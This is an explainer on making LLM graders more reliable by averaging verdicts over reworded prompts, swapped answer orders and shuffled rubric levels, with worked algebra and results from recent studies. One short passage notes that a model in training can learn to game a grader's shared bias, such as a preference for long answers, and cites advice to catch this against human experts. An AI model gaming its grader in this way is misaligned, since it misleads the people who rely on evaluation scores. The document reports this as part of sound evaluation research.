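# Averaging LLM grader verdicts over reworded prompts and reordered inputs

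## What averaging can and cannot remove from a grader's verdict

A grader, usually called a judge in research papers, is a language model that judges another text. Its prompt contains the text, some instructions and often a list of requirements, and it returns a verdict. The main attraction is low cost. Dev, Paskov and colleagues explain in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026) that expert human graders are slow and expensive. Cheaper automatic methods such as string matching tend to fail when a good answer is worded unexpectedly.

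A grader's verdict can change even when the substance of the prompt stays the same. If a developer rewords the instructions or lists the same two answers in the other order, the grader may pick the other answer. One remedy is to make such changes on purpose, collect a verdict for each version of the prompt, and average the verdicts or take a vote. This requires extra calls to the grader.

### Where graders work and what they return

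Many benchmarks depend on graders, including HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health questions. Physicians wrote criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations, and each criterion is a single requirement, such as a fact that the answer must include. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

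Graders also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher numbers. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a service that the company is now withdrawing, describes using the grader's score as that number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the idea to medicine and science, with a rubric (a list of criteria) of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. A common way to turn the verdicts on these items into one reward is to add up the points for the criteria met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) that quite different patterns of verdicts can then earn the same reward.

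Verdicts come in three formats. In a pairwise choice, the grader sees two answers and names the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. When it scores on a scale, it sees one answer and returns a number; *JudgeStealer* (2026) uses the common name "pointwise" for this. In a met/not met verdict, it sees one answer and one criterion and returns yes or no. Pairwise choice is of limited use when the evaluator has only one answer, or wants to know how good an answer is and not just whether it beats another. Scores can be averaged directly, while pairwise choices and yes/no verdicts are usually combined by a vote.

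Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that graders are non-deterministic and need calibration against human graders before anyone can rely on their accuracy. Averaging addresses the non-determinism but does not replace calibration.

### Four changes that leave the question alone

Consider a short invented prompt:

> Score each answer from 1 to 3 on the criteria below, then name the better answer.
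>
> Question: Why does bread dough rise?
>
> Answer A: Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off gas, which the dough traps.
>
> Answer B: Dough rises because warm flour expands.
>
> Criteria: the answer gives the right cause; a ten-year-old could follow it.
>
> Scores: 1 = meets neither criterion; 2 = meets one; 3 = meets both.

A developer can put the answer about flour before the answer about yeast, list the score levels from 3 down to 1, or put the criterion about the ten-year-old before the criterion about the cause. The developer can also change the opening sentence to "Using the criteria below, give each answer a score between 1 and 3 and say which is better." None of these changes has any bearing on why dough rises, so the correct verdict stays the same. When the answers switch places, the letter A refers to a different text, so the developer has to translate the letters back before combining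 the results.

Two answers have only two orders, so two calls cover both. Three score levels have six orders, and ten rubric criteria have more than 3.6 million. Unlike orders, the possible wordings of a prompt can't all be listed, so any set of them is a sample.

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to ask for the same judgment, but rewording a prompt can easily change the judgment it asks for. Kishore argues in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) that a rewording that adds a criterion is a different instrument, not another version of the same one. For example, in the prompts that Peng, Qi and colleagues print in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the strict version asks for "yes" only if the response covers the criterion explicitly and completely, whereas the flexible version accepts equivalent wording. These prompts set different standards,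 so averaging over them would mix two questions.

Kishore counts the requested output format among the harmless features that a developer may vary. But Messing, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), wants the answer format held constant along with the task, the rubric and the amount of reasoning, because a new format can change how software reads the answer, or even what the grader is measuring. Messing's rule seems safer for averaging, since an error in reading the output would otherwise look like sensitivity to wording.

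### What shrinks and what stays

Suppose the verdict is a score and the answer has a known correct score. The score from a single call differs from the correct one for three reasons.

The error in a grader's score has three parts. The shared error is the gap between the correct score and the grader's average over all wordings and orders. The wording effect is how far the grader's average under a particular wording lies above or below its overall average. The last part is call noise, which arises because language models choose their words partly at random, so sending the same prompt twice can produce different scores.

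*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the wording effect from call noise using two imaginary graders that each pick answer A half of the time. The first picks at random under every prompt. The second always picks A under half of the prompts and always picks B under the rest. Their averages are identical, but repeating a single prompt reveals variation only in the first grader, because the second changes its verdict only when the wording changes.

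Now take K wordings at random, send each of them R times, and average all the scores. The shared error sits in every score, so it survives in full. The wording effects are positive for some wordings and negative for others, and they partly cancel across K of them. Call noise partly cancels across all K × R calls. If the wording effects and the call noise each average out to zero and are independent of one another, the cross terms vanish when one squares the total, and what remains is

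> expected squared error = (shared error)² + wording variance / K + call variance / (K × R)

where a variance is the average squared size of the deviation in question. The same reasoning covers orders, with K counting versions of the prompt instead of wordings. The formula does assume random draws from a large pool. Where a developer can use every member of the pool, as with the two orders of two answers, that part of the variation disappears altogether instead of shrinking by half.

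Some made-up numbers show the proportions. Let the shared error be 0.5 points, the wording variance 0.16 and the call variance 0.09.

| Calls | Shared error, squared | Wording | Call noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Four repeats of one prompt | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.0225 | 0.4325 |
| Four wordings, one call each | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0.3125 |
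| Sixteen wordings, one call each | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.2656 |

Four repeats of one prompt and four wordings use the same number of calls and have the same call-noise term, but the four wordings have a lower error because they also reduce the wording term. Repeating one prompt can't reduce the error below 0.41. Even unlimited wordings can't reduce it below 0.25, and going from four wordings to sixteen quadruples the number of calls but lowers the error by less than 0.05. In points on the scale, the typical error (the square root of the last column) falls from about 0.71 with one call to 0.56 with four wordings, and the lowest it can reach is 0.5.

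Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, can look cheaper than averaging. It usually reduces call noise, but as Kishore notes, it does not reduce the variance that comes from the prompt, so the developer gets more consistent verdicts from one arbitrary wording.

Kishore and Messing both give formulas that divide the variances in this way, with more terms for designs that use several graders. Neither formula includes the shared error. Both formulas concern reliability, and Messing treats correctness as a separate question that requires outside data on the right answers.

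How much the wording term matters also depends on how the verdicts are used. Some wordings make a grader equally harsher on every answer, while others change how it ranks the answers. Kishore separates the two because a uniform shift leaves the ranking unchanged but can push an answer below a pass mark. Someone who only wants to rank two models may therefore have less wording variance to average away than someone who sets a threshold.

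### When a vote makes things worse

When verdicts are yes/no, a developer usually wants a single yes or no at the end, so they take the majority. Unlike an average, a majority discards the size of the split.

Take a criterion on which 60% of all reasonable wordings lead to the right verdict, leave call noise aside, and draw five wordings at random. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right. There are ten ways to pick which three are right and five ways to pick which four, so the probability is

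> 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The vote raises the chance of a right verdict from 60% to 68%. On a criterion where only 40% of the wordings lead to the right verdict, the vote lowers the chance from 40% for a single call to 32%. More votes widen the gap, and a majority of nine is right 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. Peng and colleagues make the same point about repeated calls with a single prompt, where a majority reinforces the wrong label whenever a single call is right less than half of the time.

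The verdicts alone don't show whether voting helps or hurts on a given criterion, because three yeses and two noes can occur whichever answer is correct. Over a whole benchmark, the effect depends on the mix of criteria. If the grader is right 60% of the time on four fifths of the criteria and 40% of the time on the rest, voting over five wordings raises overall accuracy from 56% to 61%, but the overall figure doesn't show that accuracy fell on the remaining fifth. With an even mix, accuracy stays at exactly 50%.

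Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, split the probability p of a wrong verdict into squared bias, p², and variance, p(1 − p). On the unfavourable criterion, a single verdict has squared bias 0.36 and variance 0.24. A vote over five wordings lowers the variance to about 0.22 but raises the squared bias to 0.47. On the favourable criterion, the vote lowers the variance by the same amount and also lowers the squared bias, from 0.16 to 0.10. Unlike an average, a vote therefore changes the bias, and it can raise or lower it.

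Keeping the share of yeses instead of taking a majority vote avoids the damage, at least as measured by squared error. Suppose the right verdict is yes, counted as 1, and 40% of wordings return it. A single verdict has an expected squared error of 0.60, while the share of yeses among five wordings has 0.36 + 0.24/5, or about 0.41. A training reward can be a fraction, and OpenAI advises developers to use a smooth score there instead of pass/fail. But the share will still tend to fall below one half, and rounding it to a yes or a no gives the same verdict as a majority vote.

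### Stability, closeness and agreement

An experiment on averaging can measure three different things, and an improvement in one need not carry over to the others.

A grading procedure is stable if the whole procedure returns the same verdict when it is run again with other wordings and orders. The dependence on wording and order that remains after averaging is the residual sensitivity. Measuring it requires more calls to the grader but no correct answers. In the voting example, two separate majorities of five agree with each other 57% of the time, compared with 52% for two single verdicts. Those figures are the same whether 60% or 40% of the wordings give the right verdict. Majority voting raises accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second, so the gain in stability can't be used to tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

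Closeness to the grader's own average refers to how far the combined verdict lies from the grader's average verdict over all wordings and orders. A large batch of calls can approximate that average. In the scoring example, averaging over four wordings reduces the expected squared distance from 0.25 (wording and call variance together) to 0.0625. Closeness and stability usually improve together, but a developer who tests stability by rerunning one prompt can mistake stability for closeness. Averaged over enough repeats, that prompt yields nearly the same number every time, but the number is still typically 0.4 points away from the grader's own average. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, therefore warns against using agreement between repeated calls to judge whether verdicts depend on wording.

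Measuring a grader's agreement with humans or with a correct answer requires labels from outside the grader. These labels are imperfect too. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of people labelled the same criteria and agreed on about 90% of them before the researchers settled the differences. Still, only comparison with outside labels can expose an error that the grader's verdicts all share. Kishore gives the example of a grader that rewards length under every wording. Its scores are highly consistent, and the length bonus even raises the standard reliability coefficient, because it is counted as a real difference between the answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automatic essay scoring, describes averaging in such a case as "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

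Agreement between wordings is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Disagreement is more informative, because if a grader gives opposite answers to two paraphrases of the same yes/no criterion, at least one answer must be wrong.

The shared error also causes a problem in training, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards. If the grader prefers long answers under every wording and in every order, the model can exploit that preference just as easily after averaging. OpenAI's documentation recommends checking for such exploitation by comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, because a model that has learned to game the grader will get high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts.

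## Asking twice with the two answers swapped

Position bias is a grader's tendency to favour whatever appears at a certain place in the prompt. In a pairwise choice, it can make an answer win just because it came first. The standard remedy dates from 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks on which a language model compares chatbots' answers. They recommended calling the grader twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and declaring a winner only if the grader picks the same answer both times. If it picks different answers, the pair has an order conflict and counts as a tie.

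This procedure, known as a swap, doubles the number of calls. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) uses it to compare exam essays and extends it to a grader that may answer "tie". An essay gets 1 if it wins both calls and 0 if it loses both. Every other combination gives 0.5, including one win and one tie.

### Ties, averaged probabilities and random orders

The tie rule is already a kind of average. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two conflicting verdicts average to 0.5. But a verdict records only which answer the grader picked, so a preference of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and a developer with access to these probabilities can average them instead of the verdicts.

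Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained models on a language model's preferences instead of people's. To label a pair of texts, they asked the language model to compare them in both orders and averaged the outputs. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) cite them for this practice in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. In training, an averaged label of 0.55 preserves a weak preference that the tie rule would erase. Lee and colleagues found that training on AI preferences worked about as well as training on human ones for summaries and dialogue, but that comparison doesn't show how much the swap contributed.

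Showing each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many grader calls. RewardBench is a collection of nearly 3,000 answer pairs with a known better answer. Its standard loading script always puts the better answer first, so a grader that simply picked the first answer would score 100%. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) therefore randomised the order of each pair. A grader that always picks the first answer then scores about 50%, and position bias no longer favours the better or the worse answer on average. Each verdict is as biased as before, though, which matters if the verdict is a training label or decides which answer a user sees.

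For a benchmark average, judging each pair once in a random order can be a better use of calls than judging it in both orders. Suppose two models are evenly matched, the grader has no call noise, and it picks a different answer when the order is swapped on a share c of pairs. With 2n calls, a developer can judge 2n pairs once each, which gives the measured win rate a variance of 1/(8n), or judge n pairs in both orders, which gives a variance of (1 − c)/(4n). Single calls give the more precise estimate if c is below one half and the developer has 2n pairs to judge.

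### What the swap cancels

The effect of a swap is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Let d be the log-odds with which the grader would pick a certain answer X if position had no effect, and let b be the advantage of standing first. Then

> X shown first: log-odds = d + b
>
> X shown second: log-odds = d − b

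The average of the two is d, and half their difference is b. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *BayesJudge* for a model that also allows ties. They point out that a single order cannot separate d from b, because a high d + b can come from a good answer or a strong bias.

Take d = 0.5 and b = 2, so the grader slightly prefers X but strongly favours the first place.

| Rule | Result for X |
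|---|---|
| One call, X first | probability 0.924, so X wins |
| One call, X second | probability 0.182, so X loses |
| One call in random order | a win or a loss, depending on the coin |
| Two calls, tie if they conflict | tie |
| Two calls, average of the probabilities | 0.553 |
| Two calls, average of the log-odds | 0.622 |

Only the last rule, averaging the log-odds, recovers the unbiased probability. Averaging the probabilities gives a result too close to 0.5, because a strong bias pushes both probabilities towards the ends of the scale, where they can't move much further. The result is still on the correct side of 0.5 (above it when d is positive), so a developer who only needs a winner can use either average. A developer who needs a training label of the right magnitude has a reason to prefer log-odds.

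The tie rule loses more because it turns many of the grader's real but modest preferences into ties. If the grader always returns the more probable answer, the two calls conflict whenever d is smaller in magnitude than b. With b = 2, an answer can win only if the grader's unbiased preference for it is above 88%.

The value d equals the grader's preference without position bias only if coming first helps both answers equally. Two calls on one pair can't test this, because any two log-odds can be written as d + b and d − b. If coming first helped long answers more than short ones, part of the position effect would end up in d, and the swap wouldn't remove it. Averaging log-odds also requires access to the probabilities, which, as Norman and colleagues note, most providers of their graders don't offer. Without that access, the developer has to estimate the probabilities by repeating each order.

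A swap covers both possible orders, so with fixed wording only call noise remains, though it can still be considerable. If the grader in the example picks its verdicts at random with the stated probabilities, X wins both calls 17% of the time and loses both 6% of the time, and the remaining 77% are ties.

Swapping the answers also leaves in place any error that the two verdicts share. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons when they left length uncontrolled. If part of that preference is a mistake, swapping the summaries can't correct it, because the same one is longer in both orders. When the researchers made all the summaries about a tenth as long as the source article, the longer one won only 57%.

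### How often the order decides the verdict

Zarei and colleagues then used these trimmed summaries to measure position bias. Four language models had summarised 200 recent science articles from the Guardian. Four graders compared the summaries of each article in pairs, 1,200 pairs in all, and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers placed the article either above or below the summaries, and ran each layout with and without an option to call the summaries equal.

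The table gives the share of pairs that got different verdicts in the two orders. In the columns with an "equal" option, this includes pairs that the grader rated equal in only one order.

| Grader | Article first, forced choice | Article first, "equal" allowed | Summaries first, forced choice | Summaries first, "equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 37.7% | 45.9% | 42.8% |
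| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 39.2% | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 38.6% | 23.7% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 32.7% | 30.8% |

Under forced choice, between 24% and 53% of the pairs produced an order conflict. The direction of the bias changed with the layout. With the article on top, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader favoured the summary next to the article. The bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the grader, so a developer who changes the layout can't keep using an old correction.

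Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias of three graders on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. In the notation above, where a negative b favours the second place, they found b of about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. (Their own parameter is half as large.) The DeepSeek estimate is compatible with no bias. Ignoring ties, these values imply that the second of two equally good summaries wins about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time. Haiku's two verdicts differed on 908 pairs. On 794 of these it picked whichever summary came second both times, and on one it picked whichever came first both times. With Haiku's estimated bias, averaging probabilities would turn the unbiased 0.622 of the earlier example into about 0.505.

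All three graders lean towards the second place, so their biases would add up if each saw the answers in the same single order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining different graders cancels their position effects, but swapping the answers for each grader is safer. The graders' prompt puts the source text above the summaries, so Haiku's lean also breaks the pattern that graders favour the summary next to the article. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second place in that layout in both experiments. The pattern is a useful warning about layout but too unreliable to predict a new grader's bias.

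Summaries of equal length by capable models are close in quality, which makes them a hard test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLM graders on both easy and hard pairs. For each of 650 questions, the graders compared six answers, two at a time and in both orders. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. The figures were 14% and 44% for GPT-5-Chat, and 22% and 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also include call noise, because the researchers used the default temperature and called each order once.

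The contrast between easy and hard pairs fits the algebra, because a bias reverses a verdict only if it is larger than the grader's preference. A conflict rate measured by comparing a strong model with a weak one is therefore a poor guide to reinforcement learning, where the grader often has to rank several answers from the same model. People find such pairs hard too. When Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, the verdicts were inconsistent on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones, though these figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

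### Stable verdicts can still depend on order

Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders from nine providers in March and April 2026. For 17 of the graders, they swapped the answers and also repeated each comparison three to five times. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench and 350 from JudgeBench, whose labels are based on objective correctness. The table shows six of the graders. Repeatability is the chance-corrected agreement between identical calls on MT-Bench, with a maximum of 1.

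| Grader | Repeatability | Verdict changes with order, MT-Bench | Verdict changes with order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader, but its verdicts changed most often with the order of the answers on MT-Bench. Repeating the same prompt would hardly have altered its verdicts, while swapping the answers once changed them on almost a fifth of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts on 2% to 4% of pairs, so the second call rarely alters anything for graders like these on similar pairs.

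Norman and colleagues also report how far the share of verdicts favoring the answer shown first is from one half. This distance was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they treat anything above 0.10 as severe. These values are hard to reconcile with the table. If every verdict names a winner, a distance of 0.192 means that the two verdicts conflict on at least 38% of the pairs, twice the rate they found on MT-Bench. Verdicts of "tie" may explain the discrepancy, since they lower the share for the answer shown first even if the grader has no bias. The rate at which verdicts change is easier to interpret.

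A grader with a small average lean can also change many verdicts when the answers are swapped. Minimax M2.7 had a distance of 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs. It may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, or its verdicts may vary from call to call, since its repeatability of 0.888 was among the lowest. A developer who checks only whether the first answer wins half of the time would miss these changes.

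Newer graders that reason at length before answering may do better than the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested. The newest of those came out in March 2026, and reasoning was switched off or limited in most of the ones that have it. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as they raised its reasoning setting from low to high, but they called the gain minor. The same model, at the medium setting, had the lowest conflict rates in the summary experiment, and these were still about 24% and 25%. Reasoning seems to make verdicts depend less on order, but not enough to make the swap unnecessary on close pairs.

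### Letting the grader call a pair equal

In the experiment of Zarei and colleagues, adding an "equal" option to the plain prompt made the verdicts less consistent in six of the eight combinations of grader and layout. Such an option should help if conflicts arise because the grader has to choose between answers of similar quality. Outright reversals did become rarer in seven of the eight combinations, but the graders often answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. With the article on top, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice on 13% of pairs, down from 27%, but it answered "equal" in just one order on another 26%.

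With the article on top, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the "equal" option on just one of the 1,200 pairs, yet its conflicts rose from 53% to 70% because it picked the first summary in 85% of calls instead of 76%. Offering an option that the grader almost never uses can evidently change how it chooses between the others. Swapping the answers can reveal this effect of the prompt's wording but can't undo it.

The "equal" option worked better when the grader also wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. With both the option and the analysis, the two orders disagreed on 11% to 36% of comparisons. That was 44% to 65% below the rate for judging the same criteria with neither addition, and the rate fell in all eight combinations. Most of the remaining disagreement concerned informativeness, where the grader has to decide which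 facts matter.

Much of this consistency came from graders answering "equal" instead of picking a winner. They answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. With the written analysis but no "equal" option, they had picked the same winner in both orders on 37% to 73%. Adding the option would therefore leave far fewer decided comparisons for someone who wants to know which of two models writes better summaries. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments, so we don't know whether people would also call those pairs equal.

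### Whether the combined verdict is more accurate

Verdicts that stay the same after a swap rarely contradict each other. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries of the same article for which a grader had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these sets had circular preferences, in which summary 1 beats summary 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. However, in the most biased combination, only 117 of 800 sets had a consistent winner in all three pairs. The lack of contradictions, like agreement between wordings, is also weak evidence that the verdicts are accurate.

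Shibata and Miyamura had each of five graders compare 5,000 randomly drawn pairs of essays, using two collections of exam essays, ASAP and TOEFL11. A small neural network turned the comparisons into a score for each essay. The researchers measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalizes large gaps more than small ones. They did this once with a single call per pair and once with the tie rule.

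| Grader | ASAP: verdict changes with order | ASAP: agreement, one call → swap | TOEFL11: verdict changes with order | TOEFL11: agreement, one call → swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611 → 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 → 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 0.630 → 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 → 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 0.661 → 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 → 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 → 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 → 0.658 |
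| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 → 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 → 0.645 |

The gains are small, and the two largest, 0.026 and 0.020, were for the weakest graders on TOEFL11. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, agreement changed by at most 0.006, which is probably noise, and it fell in three of four cases.

Part of the reason is that the single-call version was already fairly well protected against position bias. Shibata and Miyamura drew the pairs in random order, so the bias tended to cancel when the network combined thousands of comparisons. The swap also doubled the number of calls. With GPT-4o, agreement improved as the researchers added pairs, so spending the extra calls on new pairs might have brought a similar gain. The result supports swapping for weak graders but is less informative about cases where a single verdict is used by itself.

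How one combines the two calls can matter much more. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to write a short explanation and then say whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or they were equal. They compared two procedures that use the same calls. The first takes the most probable verdict in each order and then combines the two verdicts. The second averages the probabilities over both orders and then takes the most probable verdict. Choosing the correct winner earned one point, and a tie earned half a point.

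On RewardBench, averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. On MT-Bench comparisons where the human judges were unanimous, it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%. The procedures can differ only on pairs where the two calls disagree, so the whole gain came from those pairs. If each of those pairs had earned half a point as a tie, the averaged probabilities must have been right on roughly two thirds of them or more. This is consistent with the algebra, which shows that the probabilities can still reflect a grader's preference when position bias determines the verdicts.

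The benefit was much smaller for GPT-4o, because its verdicts conflicted less often and left less room for improvement. With only two options, averaging the probabilities instead of combining the verdicts improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points across the two benchmarks, with and without a written explanation.

Even for Llama, the averaged probabilities work best if the developer keeps them as numbers. Turning them into a winner raised the mean squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 under the tie rule to 0.265, because a wrong winner adds more squared error than a wrong tie. Giving each option a number, taking the probability-weighted mean in each order, and then averaging the two means lowered the error to 0.207, with an accuracy of 73.2%. Fractional training labels like those Lee and colleagues used therefore have an advantage over hard labels, even if both point to the same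 winner.

Written reasoning can remove much of this advantage, because the grader is usually almost certain of its verdict after an explanation. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities in pairwise choices (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.002 with an explanation and 0.065 without one. If the grader is almost certain of opposite answers in the two orders, the averaged probability is close to 0.5 and is little more informative than a tie. Wang and colleagues also found severe position bias more often with explanations, whereas Feng and colleagues found that deeper reasoning made a model built to reason more consistent. With such a model, the developer may have to repeat each order several times and count the verdicts to detect a weak preference, which costs more than the two calls of a simple swap.

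## Shuffling the score levels in a rubric

Position bias can also affect a grader that scores a single text, with no second answer to swap, because the grader still chooses from a list of score levels. A typical rubric describes a text that deserves a 1, then one that deserves a 2, and so on up to 5, and the grader picks the level that fits best.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared listing a rubric's score levels in the usual ascending order with listing them in descending or random order. Under the new orders, GPT-4o changed its score on 19% to 28% of texts and the much smaller Qwen3-8B on 32% to 46%. Some of these changes may be random variation between identical calls, even though the temperature was 0. Li and colleagues left open whether averaging several scores would help.

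Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six graders whose weights are publicly available: two sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3. The texts came from four datasets: chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, news summaries from SummEval, and short stories from HANNA. Only SummEval and HANNA have human ratings, so all comparisons with human judgment use those two.

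### Ten orders that put every score in every place

Five levels can stand in 120 orders. Xu and colleagues used ten of them, five forward rotations and five reverse ones:

> 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234
>
> 54321, 43215, 32154, 21543, 15432

Each score appears in each position twice. A 4 still means 4 wherever its description appears, so the developer can average the ten scores directly. The five forward rotations alone would put every score in every position once, and the five reverse rotations add the mirror image of each order. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) proves that an odd number of options needs at least twice as many orders as options to achieve both properties. With three levels, the same construction produces all six possible orders.

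The balance also makes the bias measurable. In a single order, a grader may often pick the fourth place because many of the texts deserve a 4. Across the ten orders, a grader that gives a text the same score every time picks each place exactly twice, or 20% of the time, whatever the score. A departure from 20% therefore shows that the order matters.

Gemma-3-27B's picks were the least evenly spread across places. On SummEval, it picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place instead, and GPT-OSS-120B's picks were the most even. In the usual ascending order, the top score comes last, so a bias like Gemma's should raise scores and a bias towards the first place should lower them.

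To measure the preference, Xu and colleagues fitted a model in which the appeal of a level is the sum of three log-odds terms: how well its description fits the text, the grader's general preference for that score, and the grader's preference for that place in the list. The place term had a standard deviation across the five places of 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B, so a place one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of a level being chosen by about 2.1 and 1.2, respectively. The place term was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of grader and dataset.

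Doubling the odds matters mostly for borderline texts. If a summary fits levels 4 and 5 equally well, a log-odds advantage of 0.72 for level 5 raises the chance of a 5 from 50% to 67%, ignoring the other levels. If the summary fits level 4 much better, by 3 in log-odds, the same advantage raises the chance of a 5 only from 5% to 9%.

The bias also depends on the number of levels. On a 0-to-1 measure of uneven choice, Gemma-3-27B reached 0.17 with two levels, 0.07 with three, 0.11 with five and 0.22 with nine. Xu and colleagues favour three or five levels, but the pattern does not hold for every grader. GPT-OSS-20B was most biased with five, and GPT-OSS-120B's bias hardly changed between three and nine. A developer should still settle the scale before averaging, because shuffling can't correct for a change of scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), about one text in five moved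 to a different category when the scale's format, range or sign changed.

### Shuffling against plain repetition

Comparing ten shuffled calls with one ordinary call would mix the effect of shuffling with the effect of repetition, so Xu and colleagues made ten calls per text under each of three procedures: the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the fixed ascending order repeated ten times. They averaged each set of ten scores and correlated the averages with human ratings. Comparing the balanced orders with the fixed order shows what changing the order adds to repetition, and comparing them with the random orders shows whether exact balance matters.

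The balanced orders beat the fixed one on 8 of the 12 combinations of grader and human-rated dataset. For Gemma-3-27B, the grader with the strongest preference, the correlation rose by 0.070 on HANNA (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.106) and by 0.027 on SummEval. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose by 0.035 on SummEval but did not rise on HANNA.

Balanced and random orders gave almost the same results. Even for Gemma-3-27B, exact balance added only 0.009 on HANNA, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.015 on SummEval, with an interval that barely excludes it. This is roughly expected with ten calls, because averaging over random orders already leaves only about a tenth of the order variance. A developer can therefore skip the rotations and shuffle the levels afresh for each call.

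Li and colleagues advise against a fully random order because it tended to lower agreement with the reference scores, although it raised agreement for GPT-4o on one human-rated dataset. Their advice concerns a single call. One random order may well be worse than a sensible fixed one, but the average over several random orders is better than both. The grading toolkit *Autorubric* (2026) shuffles the options by default but draws only one order per evaluation. Like judging each pair of answers once in a random order, this helps a benchmark average but not the individual scores.

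An earlier, February 2026 version of Xu and colleagues' paper compared balanced orders with repeats for a different set of graders, including two closed OpenAI models. The table gives the correlation with human ratings for ten repeats of the ascending order and then for the ten balanced orders.

| Grader | HANNA | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.415 → 0.446 | 0.433 → 0.444 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.433 → 0.464 | 0.429 → 0.460 |
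| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 → 0.332 | 0.388 → 0.388 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.349 → 0.378 | 0.415 → 0.440 |
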